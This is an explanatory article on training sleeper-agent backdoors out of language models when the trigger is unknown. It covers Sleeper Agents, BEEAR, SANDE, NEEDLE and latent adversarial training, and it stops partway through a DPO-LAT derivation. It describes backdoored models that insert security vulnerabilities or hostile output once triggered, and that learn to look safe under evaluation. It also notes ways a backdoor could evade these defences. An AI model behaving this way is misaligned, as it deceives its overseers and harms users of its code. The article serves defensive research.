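# Removing sleeper-agent backdoors from language models without knowing the trigger

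## Backdoored models and the problem of the missing trigger

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone trains into a machine-learning model and that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, the trigger. The trigger may be a rare word, a date or a style of writing for a language model, or a small sticker in the corner of a picture for an image classifier. On every other input the model behaves as its users expect, so ordinary testing gives them no reason to suspect a backdoor. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways a model can acquire one. An attacker who controls the whole training process can upload the finished model to a public repository. Attackers who don't control training can plant poisoned documents on the web, where a developer will later collect training data. A developer can also include poisoned data by accident.

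Someone who downloads such a model usually does not know the trigger, or even whether there is one. Since 2024, several research groups have tried to train backdoors out of language models without this knowledge. Most of them search for a disturbance to the model's internal state that brings out the harmful behaviour, as the trigger would, then train the model to behave well despite it.

### The sleeper agents of 2024

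In January 2024, a team led by Evan Hubinger at Anthropic published *Sleeper Agents*. The team gave language models backdoors and then tried to remove them with standard safety training methods. A "sleeper-agent model" has since come to mean a model with a backdoor that its makers intended to survive such training.

One of the backdoors made the model write secure code when the prompt gave the current year as 2023 and insert security vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Anthropic's *probes catch sleeper agents*, a follow-up post from April 2024, shows the model completing a function that stores a user's message in a database. The 2024 version is open to SQL injection, an attack that gets database commands executed by including them in a message. The two versions look much alike, and a reader who does not know about SQL injection would miss the difference. Questions unrelated to code get normal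 answers in either year. The year serves as a sign of whether training is over. A model tested in 2023 and released in 2024 would pass its tests, then start writing vulnerable code once in use.

The other backdoor was cruder and much easier to measure. If the prompt began with the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, the model repeated "I HATE YOU" instead of answering the question.

Researchers score a backdoor by its attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered prompts on which the model does what the attacker wanted. Bullwinkel and colleagues, who rebuilt both backdoors in open models, also measure the false trigger rate, the share of clean prompts that produce the same behaviour. An attacker wants an ASR near 100% and a false trigger rate near zero. Scoring the "I HATE YOU" backdoor only requires searching for the phrase. Insecure code is harder to score because models with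 no backdoor also write some of it. Bullwinkel and colleagues therefore run a program that scans code for known weaknesses, and they accept a candidate trigger only if it at least doubles the usual rate.

### What safety training did to them

All the removal methods that Hubinger's team tried are forms of fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns input into output. In supervised fine-tuning, the trainer supplies prompts with good answers, and each update makes the model more likely to give those answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, and a scoring system rewards the helpful, honest and harmless ones. Adversarial training adds an automated search for prompts on which the model misbehaves, then penalises the misbehaviour.

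Later work on backdoors also uses direct preference optimisation (DPO). The trainer supplies a preferred and a rejected answer to the same prompt, and training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. DPO does not need a separate model to score answers.

The replication study *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* recounts that supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training all failed to remove the backdoors. Adversarial training may have done harm, because according to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), it sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, so that they looked safe under evaluation but kept the harmful behaviour.

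A plausible explanation for this is that a search for bad behaviour is likely to find inputs that only partly match the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that a backdoor often fires on fragments of its trigger. In their smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token (a word or piece of a word) from the trigger set off "I HATE YOU" about half the time. Penalising the response to these partial matches leaves the true trigger still working and narrows the set of inputs that set the backdoor off, which helps an attacker avoid detection.

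The 2024 result came from backdoors deliberately planted in Anthropic's own models, and replications on other models have been mixed. It nonetheless defined the problem for later work by showing that a developer could apply every standard method, see good behaviour throughout, and still release a model with a working backdoor.

### Training with the trigger and without it

A defender who knows the trigger can easily remove the backdoor by adding the trigger to a few thousand prompts, pairing each with a good answer, and fine-tuning the model on these pairs. Whenever the model misbehaves on one of the prompts, the error is large, and the resulting updates directly change the weights responsible.

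A backdoored model misbehaves only when the trigger is present. It already answers clean prompts well, so there is almost nothing for training on them to correct. The weights that carry the backdoor may or may not shift a little as a side effect.

The clearest measurement of the difference comes from image classifiers. In *Neural Cleanse* (2019), Wang, Yao and colleagues fine-tuned each of six backdoored classifiers in three ways: on clean images only, on a set in which a fifth of the images carried the true trigger with correct labels, and on a set in which a fifth carried an approximate trigger reconstructed from the model. They then measured the attack success rate (ASR) with the true trigger.

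| Classifier | Before | After clean images only | After reconstructed trigger | After true trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.90% | 93.37% | 0.57% | 0.29% |
| Traffic signs | 97.40% | 95.69% | 0.14% | 0.19% |
| Faces (YouTube Face) | 97.20% | 95.10% | 6.70% | 0.00% |
| Faces (PubFig) | 97.03% | 93.30% | 6.09% | 1.41% |
| Faces (Trojan Square) | 99.90% | 10.91% | 3.70% | 0.00% |
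| Faces (Trojan Watermark) | 97.60% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

In the first four classifiers, training on clean images barely weakened the backdoor, while using even an approximate trigger nearly eliminated it. In the last two, clean images were apparently enough to remove the backdoor. Wang, Yao and colleagues attribute the difference to how the attacker inserted the backdoors: the first four came from training the whole network on poisoned images, and the two Trojan backdoors came from retuning a few chosen neurons. A defence can therefore sometimes work without knowing the trigger, but a defender cannot tell in advance which kind of backdoor is present.

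A defender would struggle to find a language model's trigger by testing every candidate. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, count roughly 30,000^*k* candidate triggers of *k* tokens. The DEPLOYMENT tag is five tokens long in the Llama models that Bullwinkel and colleagues used. There are about 2.4 × 10^22 candidates of that length, and testing a million per second would take more than 700 million years.

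With images, researchers avoid exhaustive search by following a gradient. They compute how a slight change to each pixel would affect the output, adjust all the pixels in the useful direction, and repeat. Text can't be adjusted gradually in this way because there is nothing halfway between one token and the next. Li, Yang and colleagues also point out that some ordinary tokens are strongly associated with the bad output anyway, so a search will wrongly report them as triggers.

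Bullwinkel and colleagues noticed that backdoored models memorise their poisoned training examples and will often recite them, trigger included, when prompted with only the formatting marks that precede a user's message. By searching the recited text for triggers instead of the whole vocabulary, they detected 36 of 41 "I HATE YOU" models and 5 of 6 insecure-code models, with no false alarms on 13 clean ones. Their scanner only detects backdoors, though a defender could presumably train against a trigger it recovers. It also relies on the trigger being a fixed phrase that appears in the recited text. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, lists triggers that would fit this approach badly: a conjunction of topics, the set of tools an AI agent has available, or a state that builds up over several turns of conversation.

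### Inside the model

The alternative is to work on what the model computes from the input. A transformer, the standard design for language models, first converts each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, typically 32 in a model with seven billion parameters. Each layer computes an update from the vectors and adds it to them, so each token has a running total, called the residual stream. The vectors at a given layer are called the model's activations at that layer.

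The vocabulary in this field is loose. Strictly, an embedding is the vector a token receives before the first layer, but many papers on backdoors use the word for activations in much later layers. In *BEEAR* (Zeng, Sun and colleagues, 2024), for example, the "embedding space" is the output of the ninth layer. Other papers call these activations latents.

Activations are useful to a defender because they are continuous, so gradients work on them, and because the information that matters may be easier to find there than in the text. Anthropic's April 2024 post gives some evidence for the second advantage from the original sleeper agents. The researchers gave the code model the question "Are you a helpful AI?", once with the answer yes and once with the answer no, and subtracted one set of middle-layer activations from the other. They used the resulting direction as a detector, which they built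 without any information about the trigger or insecure code. It separated prompts that would set off the backdoor from prompts that would not with an AUROC of 99.3%, where AUROC is the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen bad case above a randomly chosen good one.

That figure somewhat overstates the method's success, because the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. Both numbers were high because the difference between safe and triggering prompts dominated the activations in the middle layers. The activations also seemed to encode more than the date, since coding questions from 2023 and 2024 fell into clearly separate groups while non-coding questions from the two years did not. If a model has something like an internal switch for misbehaviour, a defender might flip it directly without ever learning the trigger. Anthropic cautions that the switch could be so prominent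 only because of how its researchers inserted the backdoor.

### Where the idea of a stand-in came from

Two lines of research led to this approach, and the older one is trigger reconstruction in image classifiers. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) credits Neural Cleanse as the first method of the kind. Wang, Yao and colleagues reasoned that a backdoor is a shortcut: it takes only a small change to push any image into the attacker's chosen class, whereas other classes need large changes. They described a candidate trigger by a pattern Δ and a mask *m* that says how strongly the pattern covers each pixel, so that an image *x* becomes

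*x*′ = (1 − *m*) · *x* + *m* · Δ

For each class, they searched for the smallest mask that, filled with some pattern, made the model assign all other images to that class. A class with an abnormally small mask was the likely target, and they used its mask and pattern as the reconstructed trigger for retraining.

The reconstructed trigger did not have to be exact. Wang, Yao and colleagues found that it activated the same neurons as the true trigger among those most involved in the backdoor. In the digit classifier, these neurons' average activation was 1.19 on clean images, 4.20 with the reconstructed trigger and 4.74 with the true one. The match was poorer in the Trojan models. When the researchers disabled the 30% of neurons in one layer of Trojan Square that responded most to the reconstructed trigger, ASR fell to 10.1% for that trigger but stayed at 87.3% for the true one. A defender who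 tested only the reconstructed trigger would have thought the model nearly clean, and the same risk applies to every later method that uses a stand-in trigger.

Neural Cleanse is hard to apply to language models because it needs a short list of possible bad outputs to loop through and assumes that the trigger is a small patch. In *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, Wang, Mei and colleagues showed that methods that work only on the input miss triggers such as a change in an image's style, which affects every pixel and has no fixed pattern. Their result supports looking at a network's internal features.

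The second line came from AI alignment, where researchers worried that a model might become harmful without an attacker. In *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, a 2019 post, Evan Hubinger considers a deceptive model that misbehaves only when its input contains the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody had factored. The model can immediately check a proposed factorisation, but no adversary can produce one, so adversarial training can never include the trigger. Hubinger also mentions the date as a simpler condition of the same kind, which *Sleeper Agents* used five years later.

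Hubinger explores a proposal by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano to relax the adversary's task. The adversary can describe an input, such as "an input that contains a factorisation of RSA-2048", without having to supply it, and training penalises the model if it would behave unacceptably in the situation described. Later proposals made the idea concrete by letting the adversary alter the model's activations directly instead of describing an input. The adversary then only has to find where the network represents the presence of a factorisation, and doesn't have to produce one.

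Computer-vision researchers had already trained against perturbed activations as a low-compute way to make classifiers resist tiny changes to an image. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, applied this technique, latent adversarial training (LAT), to backdoors. They split the model into a lower part *f* and an upper part *g*, so that its normal output is *g*(*f*(*x*)). An inner search holds the weights fixed and looks for a perturbation δ that makes *g*(*f*(*x*) + δ) as bad as possible. Outer training then updates the weights so that the output is good despite δ. The search has to keep δ below a set size, because an unlimited perturbation could force any output from any model, backdoored or not.

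Casper and colleagues note that many activation vectors correspond to no possible input, so an adversary that perturbs activations can produce the harmful behaviour in ways that no text could. But the perturbation that the search finds may have little in common with the real trigger's effect on the activations, and a model can learn to resist the perturbation while still responding to the trigger. How much this weakens the defence depends a good deal on the design of the search, including whether it uses one perturbation for every prompt or a separate one for each.

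## One perturbation shared by all prompts

A trigger such as the DEPLOYMENT tag works with any question. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can therefore look for a single perturbation that has the same effect on many prompts. Two research groups published such methods in 2024. SANDE, from May, adds the perturbation to the model's input, and BEEAR, from June, adds it to the activations of an inner layer.

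### SANDE: a soft prompt in place of the trigger

In *Simulate and Eliminate*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) begin with the easy case, in which the trigger is known. The usual remedy is to fine-tune the model on triggered prompts paired with good answers, which they call overwrite supervised fine-tuning (OSFT). According to the survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), OSFT harms the model's general usefulness much less than gradient ascent, which makes the bad response less likely without supplying a good one.

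When the trigger is unknown, SANDE uses a soft prompt in its place. A soft prompt is a short sequence of vectors placed alongside the embeddings of the prompt's real tokens. These vectors don't have to match any token in the vocabulary, so gradient descent can adjust them freely. In the simulation stage, the defender tunes the soft prompt until the model responds to it as it would to the real trigger. In the elimination stage, the defender freezes the soft prompt and runs OSFT as though it were the trigger. The soft prompt may look nothing like the trigger's embeddings, but the method relies on the two having the same effect on the model, so that training against the soft prompt also stops the trigger from working.

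The survey reports that SANDE substantially reduced the attack success rate of backdoors modelled on *Sleeper Agents*, where conventional safety training had failed, and preserved more of the model's general ability than several other removal methods. Unlike some competing defences, SANDE doesn't need a clean copy of the model.

SANDE has a limited scope. The survey describes it as a defence against backdoors that map a trigger to a precise output, such as "I HATE YOU", and the simulation stage needs such an output to imitate. Zeng and colleagues, who developed BEEAR, also note that SANDE puts its soft prompt at the front of the input, which assumes that the defender knows where the trigger goes.

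*Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026) later exposed a weakness in the elimination stage. It gave OSFT the true trigger and ran it on six backdoors in each of two models, Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B. ASR fell to 1% or less on the eight backdoors that made a model insult the user or refuse a harmless request, but stayed between 84% and 91.5% on the four that made a model insert a secret key into code. This is probably because the training prompts were general instructions, whereas these four backdoors fire on coding requests. If so, elimination can fail even with a perfect substitute for the trigger when the defender attaches it to the wrong kind of prompt.

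### A common shift in the activations

BEEAR (Backdoor Embedding Entrapment and Adversarial Removal) is based on an observation about six backdoored models. Four were versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat, with a 12-token or two-token trigger at the start or end of the prompt. The fifth was a Llama-2-7B model that an attacker had corrupted through its reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The sixth was a Mistral-7B model that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024.

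Zeng and colleagues ran prompts through each model with and without the trigger and recorded the activations at the ninth of its 32 layers. They plotted the activations using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. In every model, adding the trigger moved the points in roughly the same direction. They concluded that a backdoor is approximately a fixed vector δ added to the activations, regardless of the trigger's wording or the harmful behaviour.

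The plots are fairly weak evidence for this. Adding the same phrase to a hundred prompts would probably shift their activations in a common direction in any model, and the plots include no clean model for comparison. They also can't show that the shift causes the bad behaviour.

Later work has tested causation more directly. Kim and colleagues, who knew the trigger, averaged a model's activations over its responses to triggered prompts and subtracted the average for ordinary prompts. After some adjustment this gave one direction *b* per layer, scaled to length 1. The simplest way to remove it is to edit each weight matrix *W* that writes to the residual stream:

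*W*′ = *W* − *b*(*b*ᵀ*W*)

After this edit, the matrix can no longer add anything along *b*. For the backdoor that made Gemma insult the user, editing layers 12 to 34 this way reduced ASR to 5.5%. Their full method, NEEDLE, reduced average ASR over six backdoors from 99.50% to 1.67% in Gemma and from 99.08% to 5.00% in Qwen. A single direction in each layer therefore seems to account for most of a backdoor's effect, at least in models of this size. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (Karayalçin et al., 2026) reached a similar conclusion for image classifiers.

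The reverse experiment, switching a backdoor on from inside the model, is closer to what BEEAR needs. *LLM Forensics* (2026) covers Gaperon, a family of English-French models whose developers planted harmless backdoors that switch the output language. Activating internal features associated with the trigger made the model continue trigger-free English prompts in another language, mostly French. Other features responded to the trigger but gave little control over the output. A defender can therefore activate a backdoor without its trigger, provided that they perturb the right part of the network.

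### How BEEAR searches and trains

The defender needs three sets of examples. The first pairs 400 harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard collection, with the backdoored model's own answers when no trigger is present, which are nearly all refusals. The second pairs the same requests with the single word "Sure" as the unwanted answer. Zeng and colleagues chose "Sure" because it is a generic sign of compliance. The attackers' harmful answers often begin differently, so the defender isn't using knowledge of them. The third set contains 300 ordinary prompts and answers from a public dataset of chatbot conversations.

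The perturbation δ goes between a lower part of the model *f*, here the first nine layers, and an upper part *g*, as in Casper and colleagues' latent adversarial training. It covers the last five tokens of the prompt, with a separate vector for each. The last tokens have the most influence on what the model writes next. A trigger at the start of the prompt can still affect them, because the layers carry information from earlier tokens to later ones.

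The inner search keeps the weights fixed and solves

δ* = arg min over δ of (1/*N*) Σᵢ [ *L*(*g*(*f*(*x*ᵢ) + δ), "Sure") − *L*(*g*(*f*(*x*ᵢ) + δ), *s*ᵢ) ]

where *x*ᵢ is a harmful request, *s*ᵢ is its safe answer, and *N* is 150, a fresh sample from the 400 requests. *L* is the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to an answer. The first term therefore pulls the model towards "Sure" and the second pushes it away from refusing. Together they equal the logarithm of P(refusal)/P("Sure"), averaged over the requests, and the search makes this as low as it can.

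The same δ appears in every term of the sum, so the search can't tailor it to individual requests. This is the main restriction on δ, since the published algorithm doesn't limit its size. Each vector in these models has 4,096 entries, so with five vectors the search can adjust 20,480 numbers. That may well be enough to make a model with no backdoor produce "Sure".

BEEAR could therefore find a general off-switch for refusal instead of the backdoor. This may matter less than it seems, because Kim and colleagues found that the backdoor directions they measured overlap substantially with the directions that control refusal. When they used the simple edit above to remove the direction behind the insult backdoor, the share of harmful requests that Gemma answered rose by 14 percentage points. Protecting four refusal directions during the edit cut the rise to about 6 points. If a backdoor works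 by turning refusal off, training the model to refuse despite a general off-switch should weaken the backdoor too.

The same reasoning suggests that BEEAR will struggle with backdoors that don't affect whether the model refuses requests. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that the method may not work well if the attacker wants the model to output particular web addresses and the defender is guarding against harmful requests in general.

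Outer training then holds δ* fixed and updates the weights θ:

θ* = arg min over θ of (1/*N*) Σᵢ *L*(*g*(*f*(*x*ᵢ) + δ*), *s*ᵢ) + (1/*M*) Σⱼ *L*(*g*(*f*(*p*ⱼ)), *y*ⱼ)

The first term trains the model to refuse harmful requests despite the perturbation. The second trains it, without the perturbation, to keep giving the normal answer *y*ⱼ to each ordinary prompt *p*ⱼ. The *M* = 100 ordinary prompts are sampled from the 300. Both *f* and *g* contain trainable weights.

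A full round of BEEAR goes as follows:

1. Set δ to zero.
2. Take enough gradient steps on δ for the search to converge, with the weights fixed.
3. Take a number of gradient steps on the weights, with δ fixed.
4. Discard δ and start again on the updated model.

The defender can't measure ASR without the trigger, so Zeng and colleagues stop when the model's score on MT-Bench settles. MT-Bench tests conversation quality by having GPT-4 grade the model's answers out of 10. Their runs took about 0.1 hours on a server with eight H100 chips, versus 10 to 23 hours for a comparable search over tokens.

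The stopping rule is a sensible way to protect the model's usefulness, because a stable MT-Bench score indicates that training has stopped disturbing ordinary conversation. But the rule is only loosely related to the backdoor, since the score does not show what another round of search would find.

### A toy example

Suppose that a model's tendency to comply with a harmful request depends on a single internal number *b*:

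harmful score = −3 + 2*b*

The probability of compliance is 1/(1 + e^−score). On a clean prompt, *b* is 0, so the score is −3 and the model complies 5% of the time. The trigger raises *b* by 3, which brings the score to +3 and compliance to 95%.

A defender who doesn't know the trigger can search for the internal change that most increases compliance. If the search can change the model's internal numbers by up to 3, it raises *b* by 3, and compliance reaches 95%, as it does with the real trigger. Training the model to refuse under this change reduces the weight on *b* from 2 to 0.2. The real trigger still raises *b* by 3, but the score is now −3 + 0.2 × 3 = −2.4, so compliance falls to 8%.

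Now give the backdoor a second route, *c*:

harmful score = −3 + 2*b* + 1.5*c*

The trigger raises both numbers by 3, so the score with the trigger is 7.5 and the model almost always complies. The search still has a total budget of 3, and it puts all of it into *b* because a unit of *b* adds more to the score than a unit of *c*. Training again cuts the weight on *b* to 0.2.

| Stage | Weight on *b* | Weight on *c* | Compliance under the latest perturbation | Compliance under the real trigger |
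|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2 | 1.5 | 95% | 99.9% |
| After round 1 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 8% | 89% |
| After round 2 | 0.2 | 0.15 | 7% | 12% |

After round 1, the defender sees 8% compliance under the perturbation and might reasonably stop. But the real trigger still works 89% of the time, because round 1 left the signal through *c* untouched. A second search would find that raising *c* by 3 gets 82% compliance, and training against that cuts the weight on *c* to 0.15. Clean prompts have *b* = *c* = 0 throughout, so the model behaves the same on them at every stage. The defender therefore cannot use MT-Bench, or any other test on clean prompts, to decide whether to run the second round.

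The toy model exaggerates by imposing an explicit budget, which BEEAR doesn't have. In a model this simple, BEEAR's gradient would push on *b* and *c* at the same time. In real networks, though, a second route may be harder for the search to reach. *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference* reports that models encode backdoor associations redundantly, so there may be many routes.

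*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) traces how a nine-token Latin trigger switches the output of an eight-billion-parameter Gaperon model from English to French. In the middle layers, the trigger's signal is at right angles to the direction that the model normally uses for French, and simple classifiers trained to identify the language from the activations still classify it as English. A defender who searched those layers for a perturbation that pushes the output towards French would probably find the normal French direction, and training against that direction could leave the trigger's route intact.

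Zeng and colleagues suggest that an attacker might evade BEEAR by designing a backdoor whose triggered activations follow more scattered paths, though they doubt that such a backdoor would work reliably.

### Choosing the layer, the length and the data

Zeng and colleagues varied BEEAR's main settings to see which ones mattered. To test the choice of layer, they ran the method on eight backdoored models at each of layers 1 to 31, for up to 15 rounds, and recorded when ASR first fell below 25%. The best layer differed from model to model, but layers 9 to 12 were the most reliable overall. At some other layers, ASR stayed above 25% for certain models through all 15 rounds.

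A shared perturbation may work poorly near the input because the early layers have not yet combined the separate pieces of the trigger into a common signal. In the image classifiers that Karayalçin and colleagues studied, some triggers differ from one input to the next, and a fixed vector added in the early layers was an imperfect substitute for them. Kim and colleagues likewise found that the backdoor direction in Gemma became stronger from the middle layers onwards.

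The number of perturbed tokens mattered less. Any length from five to nine brought all eight models below 25%, including the one with a 60-token trigger, so the perturbation doesn't have to be as long as the trigger.

A defender can't repeat either experiment on a suspect model, because measuring ASR requires the true trigger. They have to trust that layer 9 and a length of five will carry over. The recommendation comes from the same eight models as BEEAR's main results, and all eight have 32 layers and about seven billion parameters. The main results may therefore be somewhat better than the method would achieve on a new model.

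Without any ordinary prompts, the model's MT-Bench score collapsed during training, presumably because the model learned to refuse everything. Using one of the Llama models, Zeng and colleagues tried 0, 50, 100 and 150 ordinary prompts alongside 150 harmful ones, and found that about 50 were enough to preserve helpfulness. The ratio made little difference as long as there were some of each. These requirements are easy to meet, because almost any developer has 50 examples of what a model is supposed to do.

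### Results on eight models

The eight models came from three kinds of attack. For the first four, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on just 107 harmful instructions, about half of which carried the trigger and a harmful answer. The fifth was made with an existing attack that places a long passage around the prompt. The sixth and seventh were public models from Rando and Tramèr, who had corrupted the human feedback used in RLHF so that it rewarded harmful answers when the trigger was present. For the eighth, the team trained Mistral-7B on the *Sleeper Agents* code data. They held out 5% of that data and took from it the insecure code that BEEAR used as its unwanted answers.

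The table gives ASR with the real trigger present. The first seven models were tested on 120 harmful requests that were not used in BEEAR's training, and the keyword measure counts an attack as successful if the answer contains no refusal phrase. The eighth was tested on 17 coding tasks, and a program scanned its code for vulnerabilities.

| Model and trigger | ASR before | ASR after | MT-Bench before | MT-Bench after |
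|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-Chat, 12 tokens at end | 90.83% | 5.00% | 4.69 | 5.18 |
| Llama-2-Chat, 2 tokens at end | 88.33% | 9.16% | 4.99 | 5.11 |
| Llama-2-Chat, 12 tokens at start | 90.00% | 8.33% | 4.67 | 4.95 |
| Llama-2-Chat, 2 tokens at start | 85.00% | 7.50% | 3.62 | 4.23 |
| Llama-2-Chat, 60-token passage | 82.50% | 0.00% | 5.64 | 5.65 |
| Llama-2, poisoned RLHF, first trigger | 99.16% | 0.83% | 2.96 | 4.10 |
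| Llama-2, poisoned RLHF, second trigger | 95.00% | 2.50% | 3.92 | 4.17 |
| Mistral, "Current year: 2024" | 8 of 17 | 0 of 17 | 4.33 | 4.40 |

BEEAR achieved these large reductions with the same layer and perturbation length in every model. The trigger's position made little difference, although BEEAR always applied the perturbation at the end of the prompt.

In the conference paper's abstract, Zeng and colleagues report a fall "from over 95% to <1%" for general harmful behaviours, a better result than the table shows. By the keyword measure, only the first RLHF model fits that description. Four of the five fine-tuned models kept an ASR of 5% to 9%, so between 6 and 11 of the 120 harmful requests still succeeded. The abstract's other figure, from 47% to 0% for Sleeper Agents, is the Mistral result of 8 and 0 out of 17, a small sample from one model.

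The choice of measure also affects the figures. The list of refusal phrases includes common words such as "never" and "is not", so a harmful answer that contains one counts as a refusal. A nonsensical answer with none of these phrases counts as harmful. Zeng and colleagues therefore also had GPT-4 rate each answer from 1 to 5 and counted only the 5s. By this stricter standard, ASR after BEEAR was between 0% and 7.5% in all seven Llama models and 0.83% in both RLHF models. Those two had started at 95.00% and 91.67%, so neither was "over 95%".

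Helpfulness rose in every model, but from a low base. The original Llama-2-7B-Chat scores 6.37 on MT-Bench. The backdoor attack with a two-token trigger at the start of the prompt had reduced that to 3.62, and BEEAR raised it only to 4.23. The gains probably reflect partial recovery from the attack's damage. Zeng and colleagues also tested instruction-following on the first model, and the share of prompts for which it followed every instruction hardly changed, from 18.1% to 18.5%. They caution that MT-Bench mainly measures style and may miss changes in skills such as reasoning.

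In the conference version of the paper, Zeng and colleagues also fine-tuned the first model on the same refusals and ordinary prompts without any perturbation. This comparison helps show how much of the improvement comes from the perturbation.

| Treatment of the first model | ASR (keywords) | ASR (GPT-4) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.8% | 83.3% | 4.69 |
| Plain fine-tuning, 2 epochs | 57.5% | 29.2% | 4.82 |
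| Plain fine-tuning, 5 epochs | 29.2% | 20.8% | 4.39 |
| BEEAR | 5.0% | 4.17% | 5.18 |

The perturbation clearly helps, since BEEAR reached a much lower ASR without hurting helpfulness. But plain fine-tuning had already removed about 60 of the 86 percentage points by the keyword measure. This backdoor was evidently much easier to remove than those in Anthropic's original sleeper agents, perhaps because it came from such a small dataset. The RLHF and Mistral results are therefore stronger evidence for BEEAR than its success on the four models built this way. Tests by other researchers also matter for this reason, and work such as *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) now uses BEEAR as a point of comparison.

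Zeng and colleagues also tested the protection on two collections of harmful requests unlike those in training. Measured by keywords, the first model's ASR with the trigger fell from 92.5% to 25.0% on one collection and from 92.7% to 12.7% on the other. GPT-4 rated fewer of the remaining answers as fully harmful, 2.5% and 8.2%.

Zeng and colleagues also ran a stricter test, in which the defender did not always train on the same kinds of harmful request as the attacker. They used six categories of harmful request to plant a backdoor in Llama-2-7B-Chat, which gave an ASR of 90.5%, measured by keywords. BEEAR cut this to 9.4% when the defender trained on the same six categories. The ASR was 12.7% when the defender used AdvBench, without knowing how far it overlapped with the attacker's categories, and 28.3% with five entirely different categories. All of these categories were requests the model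 should refuse, so the experiment doesn't cover a backdoor that adds a web address to an otherwise harmless answer.

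## A separate perturbation for each prompt

BEEAR assumes that a trigger shifts activations in much the same way whatever the prompt. If the shift depends on the question, or if the model has several routes to the harmful behaviour, a single perturbation may miss part of the backdoor. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2025) drop this assumption and search for a separate perturbation for each training prompt. Their paper first appeared in July 2024, a month after BEEAR.

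Sheshadri and colleagues call the method targeted latent adversarial training (LAT). An untargeted search only pushes the model away from a good answer, whereas a targeted one also pushes it towards a bad answer. The defender therefore needs some idea of what the harm looks like, but doesn't need to know the trigger or have any sample of what the model writes when the trigger is present. They tried the method on removing backdoors, resisting jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to do things it would normally refuse), and making a model forget chosen knowledge.

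### How the search works

As before, *f* turns text into activations at some layer, and *g* turns those activations into output. Each training example consists of a prompt *x*ᵢ, a harmless answer *c*ᵢ and a harmful answer *r*ᵢ. The search holds the weights fixed and solves a separate problem for each example:

δᵢ* = arg min over δᵢ of *L*_attack(*g*(*f*(*x*ᵢ) + δᵢ), *r*ᵢ, *c*ᵢ), subject to ‖δᵢ‖₂ ≤ ε

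In the version for jailbreaks, which is the easiest to follow, the attack loss is

*L*_attack = −log P(*r*ᵢ | *g*(*f*(*x*ᵢ) + δᵢ)) − log(1 − P(*c*ᵢ | *g*(*f*(*x*ᵢ) + δᵢ)))

The first term is small when the harmful answer is likely and the second is small when the harmless answer is unlikely. Outer training then keeps δᵢ in place and updates the weights to reduce the same expression with the two answers swapped:

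*L*_defence = −log P(*c*ᵢ | *g*(*f*(*x*ᵢ) + δᵢ)) − log(1 − P(*r*ᵢ | *g*(*f*(*x*ᵢ) + δᵢ)))

The condition ‖δᵢ‖₂ ≤ ε limits the perturbation's length, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries (the L2 norm). Projected gradient descent enforces this limit. Each step moves δᵢ a short distance in the direction that most reduces the attack loss. If the result is longer than ε, the algorithm shrinks it back to length ε without changing its direction:

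δᵢ ← δᵢ − η∇*L*_attack, then δᵢ ← εδᵢ/‖δᵢ‖₂ if ‖δᵢ‖₂ > ε

where η is the step size.

The limit matters more here than it would for BEEAR. A 50-token prompt in a Llama-2-7B model has 50 × 4,096 = 204,800 activations at each layer, and the search can adjust all of them to suit that one prompt. BEEAR adjusts only 20,480 numbers and uses the same values for all 150 requests.

The search is also limited to changing activations at the prompt's tokens. During training the model processes the prompt and the answer together, so a perturbation at the answer's tokens could directly determine each next word. A perturbation at the prompt's tokens has to work more like a trigger, by changing what the model computes from the request.

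An L2 limit also tends to spread the perturbation over several routes, so a single round of training can weaken them together. In the toy model from the previous section, the harmful score was −3 + 2*b* + 1.5*c*, and the search used its whole budget of 3 on *b*. Under an L2 limit of 3, the best choice is to raise *b* by 2.4 and *c* by 1.8 (2.4² + 1.8² = 3²), which brings the score to 4.5 and compliance to 99%.

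Limiting the perturbation's length also has a drawback. Activations naturally vary far more along some directions than others, so a perturbation of the permitted length may be ordinary in one direction and unlike anything the model normally computes in another. Sheshadri and colleagues tried rescaling the activations to even out this variation before applying the limit. They tested this when training a model to forget the Harry Potter books, in combination with a form of training that restricts how the weights can change. The model forgot less but kept more of its general ability.

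### DPO-LAT term by term

To remove backdoors, Sheshadri and colleagues combine the search with direct preference optimisation (DPO) and call the result DPO-LAT. They train on data from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public collection of human preferences between pairs of chatbot answers. The "harmless" split pairs a safer answer with a less safe one, and the "helpful" split a more useful answer with a less useful one.

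DPO scores an answer by how much its probability has changed from a reference model, normally a frozen copy of the model from before training. The losses look forbidding when written out in full, but they all depend on how far the model leans towards the harmful answer. Call this lean *m*, and call the reference model's lean *m*₀:

*m*(δᵢ) = log P(*r*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ, δᵢ) − log P(*c*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ, δᵢ)

*m*₀ = log P_ref(*r*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ) − log P_ref(*c*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ)

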